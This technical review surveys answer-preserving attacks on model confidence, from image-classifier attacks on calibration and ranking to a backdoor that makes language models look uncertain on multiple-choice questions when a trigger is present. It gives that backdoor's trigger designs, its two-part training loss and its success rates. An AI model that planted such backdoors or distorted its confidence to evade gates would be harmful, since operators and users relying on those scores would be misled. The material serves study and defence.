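# Attacks that distort language model uncertainty while keeping answers unchanged

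## How a language model's confidence is measured, and what it means to attack only that

An answer-preserving attack on a language model changes how sure the model seems of an answer without changing the answer. It targets the confidence score, a number that many systems compute alongside each answer to express how likely the answer is to be right. People and software act on this score. One common use is a confidence gate, which accepts an answer if its score clears a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person or returns nothing. An attacker who controls the score can therefore determine which answers are accepted without altering any of them.

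Research on these attacks began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, and later moved to language models and to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Most of the vocabulary comes from the classifier work and still applies, but "confidence" is harder to pin down because a language model has several confidence scores instead of a classifier's one obvious score.

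### Three kinds of confidence score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Token-probability confidence is any score computed from the probabilities of the tokens in the output. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but then a long answer looks doubtful merely because it is long. A common remedy is the geometric mean, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses for an answer of $m$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$:

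$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p_i\right)$$

If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is about 0.71. Multiple-choice questions are simpler because the answer is a single letter, whose probability can serve as the score.

Verbalized confidence is the number a model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, define it as a score derived from the output words alone, without using the model's internal state. This makes it easy to obtain from commercial models. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that their interfaces may not give access to token probabilities. Researchers have disagreed somewhat about how good the number is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found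 that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all tuned on human feedback, stated confidence typically matched accuracy better than token probabilities did, often halving the error. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, gave school mathematics problems to a small Llama model, which stated 98.8% confidence on average but got only 65.1% right. The two findings are compatible, because stated confidence can match accuracy better than token probabilities do and still be badly inflated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone does not consistently remove the overconfidence.

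A language model usually picks its next token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Sampling-based confidence scores measure how much those answers agree. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the simplest version, in which the score is the fraction of samples that give the most frequent answer (0.6 if it appears in 6 of 10). Free-text answers can have the same meaning in different words, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the sampled answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. They call this measure semantic entropy. Hobelsberger's group points out that a model that makes the same mistake every time still gets the highest confidence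 from any score of this kind.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods in these categories, with 10 based on tokens, 13 on consistency and 4 on the model's own statement. The categories can overlap. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a score that averages over the probabilities of the ten digits at the point where the model is about to write its stated confidence, so it uses token probabilities to measure verbalized confidence. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations also train small classifiers, known as probes, to predict from them whether an answer is right. An attack that changes one of these scores does not necessarily change the others, so a result about one kind of score is weak evidence about the rest.

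### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two senses. The first is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the $n$ answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ it holds:

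$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The other sense is ranking, which means that right answers should get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scores are. AUROC measures this as the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, so a gate that relies on the score tends to accept wrong answers over right ones.

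Confidence scores can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives ten answers and eight are right. If every answer scores 0.80, confidence equals accuracy and the ECE is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. If the right answers score 0.60 and the wrong ones 0.50, the AUROC is 1 and a threshold of 0.55 separates them without error, but the ECE is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.42. If the right answers score 0.81 and the wrong ones 0.83, the AUROC is zero because every wrong answer scores higher than every right one. The ECE is still only 0.014, because with ten bins of equal width all ten answers fall in the same bin, where average confidence is 0.814 and accuracy is 0.80.

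The disagreement also appears in real measurements, though less starkly. Hobelsberger and colleagues compared a score based on sequence probability alone with a hybrid score. The hybrid multiplies the negative logarithm of that probability, which is larger the less sure the model is, by the answer's average difference from other sampled answers, then converts the product into a confidence between 0 and 1. On trivia questions the two scores had the same AUROC, 0.841, with ECEs of 0.147 and 0.167 respectively. On the mathematics problems the hybrid was better calibrated (ECE 0.081 against 0.104) but worse at ranking (AUROC 0.786 against 0.838). A gate with a single threshold depends mainly on ranking, while a doctor who takes "90%" at face value depends on calibration. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, define a desirable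 score by ranking alone, but they add that a working system also needs a threshold, which its operators must set using questions with known answers. An attack that shifts all scores by the same amount can therefore defeat a gate even if the ranking stays perfect, because the threshold doesn't move with the scores.

### What an unchanged answer leaves free

One more quantity is needed, the entropy of an answer distribution. For options with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is

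$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

in units called nats. It is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when the options are equally likely. With four options the maximum is about 1.39. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, use this entropy as their measure of a language model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions.

If a model gives the four options of a question, A to D, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the terms of the sum are roughly 0.09, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.08, and the entropy is about 0.43. If the probabilities are instead 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, the first term is 0.36 and the others are 0.34 each, for a total of about 1.38, which is almost the maximum. A system that returns the most probable option answers A in both cases, even though the model is nearly certain in the first and close to picking at random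 in the second.

The chosen answer determines only which option has the highest probability. With four options, that probability can lie anywhere from just above 0.25 up to 1 without changing the answer. Temperature scaling, which Guo's group recommended for repairing calibration, uses this freedom by dividing all the logits by a constant $T$ before applying the softmax. As $T$ grows, the top probability falls towards $1/K$ for $K$ options, and as $T$ shrinks towards zero, it rises towards 1. The order of the options never changes, so accuracy stays the same. An attacker uses the same freedom to make the calibration score worse.

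Other kinds of confidence score can also change while the answer stays the same. A majority answer is the same whether it gets 4 votes out of 10 or all 10. A verbalized score consists of different tokens from the answer, so fixing the answer doesn't directly limit the score. However, if a system draws its answer at random from the second distribution above, it returns A only 28% of the time. The answer reliably stays the same there only if the system always takes the top option, a practice called greedy decoding. A claim that an answer is unchanged is therefore incomplete without a description of how the system chooses its answer.

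### The attack as a constrained problem

Write $x$ for the input, $\hat{y}(x)$ for the model's answer and $c(x)$ for its confidence score. An attacker who can alter the input looks for a nearby input $x'$ that solves

$$\text{maximise or minimise } c(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{y}(x') = \hat{y}(x), \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. An attacker who can alter the model faces the same problem with the weights in place of the input. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, state it for image classifiers in two versions. To create false doubt, the attacker shrinks the gap between the top class and its closest rival. To create false confidence, the attacker pushes the probability of the top class towards 1. Both versions carry the constraint that the predicted label must not change.

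An attack that leaves every answer unchanged can still greatly increase the ECE, and the same authors derive the maximum. Let $q$ be the model's accuracy over $K$ classes. In the worst case, every wrong answer has a confidence of 1 and every right answer has the lowest confidence that keeps it on top, about $1/K$. Wrong answers then contribute $(1-q) \times 1$ to the ECE and right answers contribute $q(1 - 1/K)$, for a total of $1 - q/K$. For a model that is 80% accurate on four-option questions, the maximum is 0.80. An attack may not reach this maximum, but high accuracy evidently offers little protection.

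An attacker who lowers every score ruins calibration but may well leave the ranking intact. The worst case, a reversed ranking, requires lowering confidence on right answers and raising it on wrong ones. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) use this strategy in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*.

Researchers vary widely in how strictly they require the answer to stay unchanged. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, regenerate the full answer after each attack and reject any altered image that changes even one token. For multiple-choice questions, Zeng's group requires only that the top-ranked option stay the same. Obadinma and Zhu require the altered prompt to remain similar to the original but place no condition on the answer, which often changes along with the confidence. Because their attack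 is not strictly answer-preserving, its results are only partly relevant here.

The older and better-known attack on neural networks has the opposite aim. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes a classifier output a chosen label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l$$

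An ordinary adversarial attack has to change the model's answer. Confidence often changes too, but along with the label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial inputs as producing wrong answers with high confidence. In the standard illustration, which *Adversarial Examples* (2018) repeats, a classifier labels a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after a change too small to see, "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. An answer-preserving attack would keep the label "panda" and change only the 57.7% confidence.

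Galil and El-Yaniv draw two practical consequences from the difference. First, an attack on confidence can use a smaller change to the input than a misclassification attack, because it keeps the input on the same side of the boundary between two classes instead of pushing it across. Second, an attack on confidence can partly succeed. It does some harm as soon as the model gives a single wrong answer more confidence than a right one, whereas a misclassification attack fails if the input doesn't cross the boundary.

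Official terminology does not yet clearly cover attacks that change a model's confidence but not its answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "evasion" as its main category for attacks on the inputs of a trained classifier and defines it by altered predictions. If "prediction" means the answer, answer-preserving attacks fall outside the category. But the same document elsewhere counts confidences among the predictions that a model returns to a user, so the definition could include these attacks.

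### How the attacks differ

The attacks differ in when they happen and in what access the attacker has. At inference time, the attacker changes a prompt or an image given to a finished model. At training time, the attacker changes the model itself, sometimes by planting a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients and can compute which small change moves the score most. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Vassilev and colleagues explain that white-box experiments are mainly useful as worst-case tests, while black-box attacks are closer to what an ordinary user of a service could do.

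The attacker is usually an outsider but can also be the model's owner. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, consider a lender that trains its own model to be uncertain about applicants it would like to turn away. The model abstains on these applicants, and the lender sends them into a laborious review instead of openly rejecting them. Securing the model against intruders does not prevent this, because the lender is the attacker.

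The lender wants the model to report low confidence in correct answers, which makes the system withhold them and creates work for reviewers. If the model instead reports high confidence in wrong answers, the system accepts them. Which error is worse depends on what the system does with rejected answers. Sending them to a competent person takes time, while refusing service outright may leave the applicant without a loan.

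| Work | What the attacker changes | Access | Direction | Must the attacker know which answers are right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galil and El-Yaniv | Image, at inference | White-box and black-box | Both | Yes |
| Obadinma and colleagues | Image, at inference | White-box and black-box | Either or both | Only to maximise the ECE |
| Zeng and colleagues | Model, in fine-tuning | Weights | False doubt | No, the model's own answers serve |
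| Rabanser and colleagues | Model, in training | Full control, as owner | False doubt | Yes, for the training data |
| Obadinma and Zhu | Prompt, at inference | Black-box | False doubt | No |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Image, at inference | White-box | Both | Tested with and without |

The last column matters most when comparing results. To reverse a ranking, an attacker has to know which answers' confidence to lower and which to raise, and few attackers would know the right answers to a large set of questions. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this as a weakness of their method for large-scale use. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore test two attackers. One has the correct labels, and its results are an upper bound on the damage. The other has no labels and uses the model's original confidence as a guide, lowering high scores and raising low ones. The better the original scores separate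 right answers from wrong ones, the more often this second attacker guesses correctly which way to push them.

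## Image classifiers: the first attacks that moved the score and kept the label

Researchers first manipulated a classifier's uncertainty to hide wrong labels. In 2017 one defence ran a network many times with some of its units randomly switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and rejected any picture on which the outputs varied too much. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) write in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* that the defence caught 96% of adversarial pictures on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a 1% false alarm rate. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then built an attack that changed the label and also reduced the variation. It evaded the defence 98% of the time but needed fairly large changes to the picture.

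Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked the uncertainty estimates of image classifiers. These classifiers output a positive number for each class, which works like a count of the evidence for it, and the probability of a class is its share of the total. Counts of 90, 5 and 5 give the same probabilities as counts of 9, 0.5 and 0.5, but represent ten times as much evidence. A low total should mean that a picture is unlike anything in the training data. The attack makes familiar pictures look unfamiliar, or the reverse. One model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 81.8 out of 100 at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, and small changes to the CIFAR-10 photographs cut the score to 22.4. The evidence can fall without changing the label, but Kopetzki's group did not require the label to stay the same,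 so the attack was not yet answer-preserving.

### Reversing the ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv added that requirement in October 2021. In their method, ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), the attacker first asks the classifier for its label. For every colour value in the picture, the attacker then computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower confidence in that label. If the label is right, each value moves by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers confidence. If the label is wrong, each value moves the other way:

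$$x' = x - s\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x c(x)\bigr), \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the label is right} \\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Lowering confidence moves the picture closer to the decision boundary, where two classes tie for first place, and a step that is too long would cross it. The attacker therefore checks the label again after the step. If the label has changed, the attacker returns to the original picture and takes a shorter step in the same direction. If the label still changes after a fixed number of tries, the attacker leaves the picture unaltered. In one example, a classifier labels both a tank and a pair of binoculars "tank". It is more confident about the real tank at first, but the attack makes it more confident about the binoculars.

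To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv consider every possible confidence gate. A gate's coverage is the share of pictures it accepts, and its risk is the error rate among them. The AURC is the average risk over all coverages. Random scores would give an AURC about equal to the model's overall error rate $e$. In the worst case, every wrong answer has a higher confidence score than every right one. The risk is then 1 until coverage reaches $e$ and equals $e$ divided by coverage after that, so the AURC is $e + e\ln(1/e)$.

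The table compares this worst case with the results of white-box attacks that could change colour values by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. SelectiveNet has an extra output trained to indicate which pictures to accept. The SelectiveNet results are for CIFAR-10, and the others are for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

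| Confidence score | Network | Overall error rate | AURC before | AURC after | Worst possible AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | EfficientNetB0 | 0.223 | 0.069 | 0.553 | 0.558 |
| Ensemble of five | ResNet50 | 0.224 | 0.064 | 0.523 | 0.559 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 runs | MobileNetV2 | 0.282 | 0.095 | 0.623 | 0.638 |
| SelectiveNet | ResNet18 | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.150 | 0.205 |

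Accuracy stayed the same except with dropout, whose randomness moved it by about a tenth of a percentage point. But the attack almost completely reversed the confidence ranking of EfficientNetB0's answers, so nearly all of its most confident 20% were wrong. At the coverage SelectiveNet was tuned for, its error rate on accepted pictures rose from 0.12% to 7.96%, which is higher than its error rate on all pictures.

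The figures for dropout and SelectiveNet come from attacks on the ordinary softmax probability, which did more harm at the limit in the table than attacks on the score that the gate used. An attacker therefore didn't need to know how these classifiers measured confidence. Ensembles gave some protection against very small changes but lost most of it at that limit.

The black-box attacker had no access to the target's gradients and used those of ten substitute networks instead. With a limit ten times larger, the attack raised the AURC of EfficientNetB0 to 0.301, still worse than random scores would give. It raised the AURC of ResNet50 to 0.457, but the substitutes were also ResNet50 networks, so that figure overstates the attack's strength.

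The changes were tiny, averaging 0.0026 in the white-box attack on EfficientNetB0, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Galil and El-Yaniv also report considerable damage from changes a tenth as large or smaller. Most of those smaller changes would be lost to rounding when the image was saved, so they matter mainly if the attacker can feed numbers directly into the network.

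### Four attacks on calibration

In 2024, Obadinma and colleagues turned from ranking to calibration and defined four attacks. The underconfidence attack creates false doubt, and the overconfidence attack creates false confidence. The maximum miscalibration attack makes the classifier underconfident when it is right and overconfident when it is wrong. The random confidence attack picks a random target between $1/K$ and 1 for each image and moves the confidence up or down towards it. The resulting scores are less extreme and look more natural, but they mean very little.

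Their main experiments were black-box, although the classifier had to return its probabilities as well as its label. The attacker alters square patches at random positions in the picture and keeps a change only if it moves the confidence in the desired direction and leaves the label unchanged. They attacked ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which uses attention, as language models do. The pictures came from CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, two sets of everyday objects, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Each attack ran on 500 test pictures, with up to 1,000 tries per picture. The table gives the ECE. Accuracy was the same before and after the attacks.

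| Model and pictures | Accuracy | Before | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
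| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

The overconfidence attack lowered the ECE in four of the six cases. On CIFAR-100 it raised the ViT's average confidence from 88% to 97%, closer to its accuracy of 93.5%. An auditor looking only at the ECE would conclude that the attack had improved the model, even though it raises confidence on wrong answers as well as right ones.

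Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. Starting from CIFAR-100 images classified with about 80% confidence, the attacker needed an average of 6.5 queries to lower ResNet-50's confidence by ten points and 9.8 to raise it by ten. For the ViT, the averages were 8.8 and 55.8.

An attacker could do more damage than these results show. The underconfidence attack only narrows the gap between the top two classes, so it stops making progress once they tie, which can happen at 50% each. Average confidence after the attack was between 40% and 61%. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *The Confidence Trap* and instead push the probabilities towards an even spread over all classes. In an example from *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025), a ResNet50 still correctly labels a picture of a Samoyed dog, but with a confidence of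 only 2.3%. Obadinma's white-box version was often weaker than the black-box one, and its underconfidence attack raised the ECE of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 to only 0.213. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the label constraint, because the gradient steps that move confidence most also tend to change the label.

### What an attacker can do without the right answers

ACE and the maximum miscalibration attack both depend on knowing which answers are right. For calibration, this knowledge adds surprisingly little. An attacker who lowers every confidence to $1/K$ puts all the answers in one bin and gets an ECE of $q - 1/K$, where $q$ is accuracy. The maximum with full knowledge is $1 - q/K$. The difference is

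$$\left(1 - \frac{q}{K}\right) - \left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right) = (1 - q)\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

which is barely more than the error rate when there are many classes. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 it is 0.12, and the measured difference between the two attacks was 0.07. The knowledge matters much more for reversing the ranking.

An attacker who doesn't know the right answers can still raise or lower confidence on every input. Ledda's 2023 paper classes lowering all confidence as a threat to a system's availability, because it overwhelms reviewers, and raising it as a threat to the system's integrity, because it lets errors through. The random confidence attack doesn't need the right answers either, and if every score reached its target, ranking predictions by confidence would be no better than chance. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the attacker could also use another accurate model's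 answers in place of the right ones, or decide whether to raise or lower confidence based on the predicted label. For example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise confidence in every "approve" and lower it in every "refuse", regardless of who would repay.

Ledda and colleagues tested only attacks that raise confidence. They concluded that ensembles were the least robust method and Monte Carlo dropout the most robust. This seems to contradict Galil and El-Yaniv, who found ensembles more resilient, but they compared ensembles with a single network. Ledda and colleagues also measured how far uncertainty could fall, while Galil and El-Yaniv measured how badly the ranking suffered.

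### Defences

Ordinary recalibration did not help. Obadinma and colleagues tested defences against the maximum miscalibration attack, which raised the ECE of an undefended ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 to 0.606. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.034 before the attack, but the attack then raised it to 0.643. A temperature fitted to clean images cannot correct errors that an attacker introduces later.

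The evidence on adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures, is mixed. Galil and El-Yaniv tested one such network and saw no significant gain, though their figures show some protection against very small changes (an AURC of 0.145 instead of 0.292) and none at the larger limit. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, examined 23 networks built to resist ordinary adversarial attacks and reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that such networks resist being pushed to the decision boundary, where doubt is greatest. The networks are also less confident to begin with, so an attacker must raise their confidence further to make it false. They prove this second effect only for problems with two classes.

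Obadinma's results suggest that this protection lowers accuracy and worsens calibration on unattacked images. After the attack on CIFAR-100, three leading robust networks had an ECE of 0.21 to 0.25, far below 0.606. But they were only 62% to 69% accurate, and their ECE was already 0.14 to 0.19 before the attack.

Obadinma's group also proposed two defences. The first trains the network on pictures altered by their own underconfidence and overconfidence attacks. On CIFAR-100 it left ResNet-50 with an ECE of 0.504, worse than the 0.431 from ordinary adversarial training, although it reduced accuracy less. The second, compression scaling, maps all confidence scores into the top part of the range. It gave the lowest ECE after the attack in five of six settings, including 0.218 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and 0.065 on Caltech-101.

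Compression scaling is weaker than these figures suggest. It relies on the model being accurate, because high scores are then nearly always close to the truth. Since the mapping keeps the scores in order, it cannot correct a reversed ranking. None of these defences provides a certificate, meaning a proven bound on how far an attack can move the score.

The altered pictures are also harder to detect than ordinary adversarial ones. On CIFAR-100, a detector that looks for unusual frequencies perfectly separated ordinary black-box adversarial pictures from clean ones, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC was 0.71 for the underconfidence attack and 0.52, close to guessing, for the overconfidence attack.

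### What changes when the input is text

ACE depends on being able to make a change to an image smaller. If a change flips the label, one half the size may leave the label the same. In text, a word can't be partly replaced, and replacing a single word can change the answer.

The closest evidence on how discrete inputs hinder these attacks comes from graph networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as the accounts in a payment system. An attacker adds or removes whole connections. Dang and colleagues first tried Obadinma's method on graphs. Raising confidence worked, but many attempts to lower it failed without finding any usable edit, mostly on nodes with about 55% confidence. They then estimated whether the top class would keep its lead after each possible edit, and preferred edits where it would. They also pursued several partial solutions at once and, when a label flipped, searched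 for edits that would restore it. With these additions they raised the expected calibration error (ECE) substantially while preserving accuracy, so discrete inputs make the search harder but don't guarantee safety.

A language model's answer is also a sequence of tokens, so there is more to hold fixed. Under greedy decoding, an altered input $x'$ leaves an answer $y_1, \dots, y_m$ unchanged only if

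$$p(y_i \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) > p(v \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) \quad \text{for every other token } v \text{ and every } i$$

An attack on an image classifier has to preserve one label from a fixed list of classes, while an attack on a language model has to preserve the token chosen from the whole vocabulary at every position. If one token changes, everything after it often changes too. Requiring only that the answer keep its meaning is less strict, but then someone has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

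Neither difficulty rules out small continuous changes altogether. An attacker can alter the images given to a vision-language model as finely as those given to a classifier. An attacker who can train a language model can adjust its weights by arbitrarily small amounts and check the answers after each adjustment.

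## A hidden trigger that makes a model look unsure on multiple-choice questions

In 2024 Zeng and colleagues used this kind of training access to build what they describe as the first backdoor aimed at a language model's confidence. The backdoored model handles ordinary multiple-choice questions as before. When a question contains the trigger, the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the options, but it should still rank the same option first. A confidence gate that uses those probabilities would then reject an answer that the model was nearly certain of without the trigger.

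### What the attacker needs

The attacker starts from a clean, published model and knows nothing about the data or settings used to train it. The attacker fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on a small set of examples, using questions gathered from the internet. The obvious way to reach victims is to publish the fine-tuned model, since many people download fine-tuned versions of open models.

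The attacker has to run the fine-tuning because the attack trains the model towards a chosen probability distribution. Ordinary training text gives one answer to a question and doesn't specify how to divide probability among the others. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) examines a weaker attacker, who can only add altered examples to someone else's fine-tuning data. Its backdoors changed what models wrote, and their success depended mainly on the absolute number of altered examples. Zeng's experiments don't establish that this weaker attacker could plant a backdoor in a model's confidence, because the attacker in those experiments also chooses the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

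The trigger must also get into the prompt. Zeng and colleagues tested three kinds:

- **Inserted text:** a short fixed string that the attacker adds near the end of the prompt.
- **Changed syntax:** a different wording of the cue that asks for the answer, with the same meaning.
- **Changed style:** a version of the opening instructions that GPT-4 has rewritten in a distinctive literary style.

A person reading the prompt might notice an odd string. The changed syntax is ordinary English, so it is harder to spot, but an operator could also use it by accident and set off the attack. All three triggers sit in parts of the prompt that the operator of a question-answering system usually writes, so an attacker who only types in questions may not be able to place them. An attacker who supplies the prompt template along with the model could.

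### A loss with two parts

Half the training examples contain the trigger and half do not. The first part of the loss applies to the triggered half. It measures how far the model's distribution over the $K$ options, $P = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$, lies from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every option $1/K$. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, P) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \ln \frac{1/K}{p_i}$$

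This term is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows without limit as any option's probability approaches zero. It is about 1.24 for the earlier example of a confident distribution (0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02) and about 0.002 for the nearly flat one (0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24). Training that reduces the term therefore moves probability from the leading option to the others.

Used alone, the term would not preserve the model's answers. It reaches its minimum when every option has exactly the same probability, so rounding errors or a slight preference for one letter would decide which option the model returned. If ties were broken at random, accuracy on six-option questions would fall to about 17%.

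The second part of the loss keeps the model's answers from changing. Before training, the attacker runs the clean model on every question and records its answers. A cross-entropy term, $-\ln p_a$, then penalises the model for giving low probability to the recorded answer $a$. The attacker needs no answer key, because the aim is to preserve the model's original answers, right or wrong. The same kind of term keeps the model behaving normally on clean questions.

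The two parts pull in opposite directions on a triggered question, and their balance can be worked out exactly. If a weight $\lambda$ multiplies the KL term, the total is smallest when

$$p_a = \frac{1-m}{K} + m, \qquad p_i = \frac{1-m}{K} \ \text{ for every other option}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

The recorded answer's probability is higher than that of every other option by $m$. As the attacker puts more weight on the flattening term, this lead shrinks but never reaches zero. With four options and a lead of 0.04, the formula gives 0.28 for the recorded answer and 0.24 for each of the others, which is the nearly flat distribution above.

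The paper's main text doesn't make clear whether the cross-entropy term applies to triggered questions. According to an appendix, the code uses a single KL term on them, with a target distribution that is even except for a slightly higher probability on the answer. By the formula above, the two versions have the same minimum if the target gives the answer the same lead over the other options.

If training reached this minimum on every triggered question, with six options and a lead of 0.04, each answer would have a confidence of 0.20, whether it was right or wrong. A model with 64% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.44 and an AUROC of 0.5. The attack would thus ruin both calibration and ranking, but it wouldn't reverse the ranking as Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on image classifiers did. Any gate with a threshold above 0.20 would reject every triggered question.

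### What the experiments found

The training set had 2,000 questions, 500 from each of four benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense and dialogue. The test set was a fifth benchmark, on document summaries. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "none of the above". Zeng's group attacked four open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

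They also tried the inserted text with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step, and on four-option biomedical questions from US medical licensing exams. The training had covered neither setting. Each cell in the table gives the attack's success rate, followed in brackets by the backdoored model's accuracy without and with the trigger. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Inserted text | Changed syntax | Changed style | Inserted text, chain-of-thought prompt | Inserted text, biomedical questions |
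|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100 (62.6 → 64.2) | 100 (61.0 → 59.8) | 100 (62.4 → 64.0) | 100 (61.4 → 62.8) | 100 (62.8 → 59.4) |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 (60.0 → 53.2) | 100 (60.2 → 61.0) | 100 (59.2 → 61.0) | 100 (61.4 → 56.0) | 98.7 (63.8 → 49.0) |
| Mistral 7B | 100 (74.6 → 63.4) | 100 (72.8 → 71.0) | 100 (70.6 → 70.4) | 76.8 (73.6 → 68.2) | 57.2 (46.5 → 44.4) |
| Yi 34B | 97.2 (73.8 → 76.8) | 96.4 (75.2 → 75.8) | 93.6 (74.4 → 72.4) | 95.6 (73.8 → 72.6) | 93.5 (60.9 → 57.3) |

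When the trigger was inserted text, the attack succeeded on 97.2% to 100% of the test questions. The other two triggers did about as well, so the backdoor doesn't depend on a strange string. It also worked with new prompts and a new subject in three of the four models, but in Mistral it succeeded on only 76.8% of questions under the chain-of-thought prompt and 57.2% of the biomedical questions.

Planting the backdoor took little training. In one of the Qwen models, the attack's success rate levelled off after about half a pass through the 2,000 questions. Zeng and colleagues also checked that the backdoored models answered clean questions about as accurately as the originals, so an operator who tested only with those would see nothing wrong.

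### How large a rise counts as success

The success rate combines two tests. In the first, the attack succeeds on a question if the trigger raises the entropy of the answer distribution by any amount. A rise from 0.430 to 0.431 counts the same as a rise from 0.43 to 1.38, although no user would notice the smaller rise and no gate would detect it.

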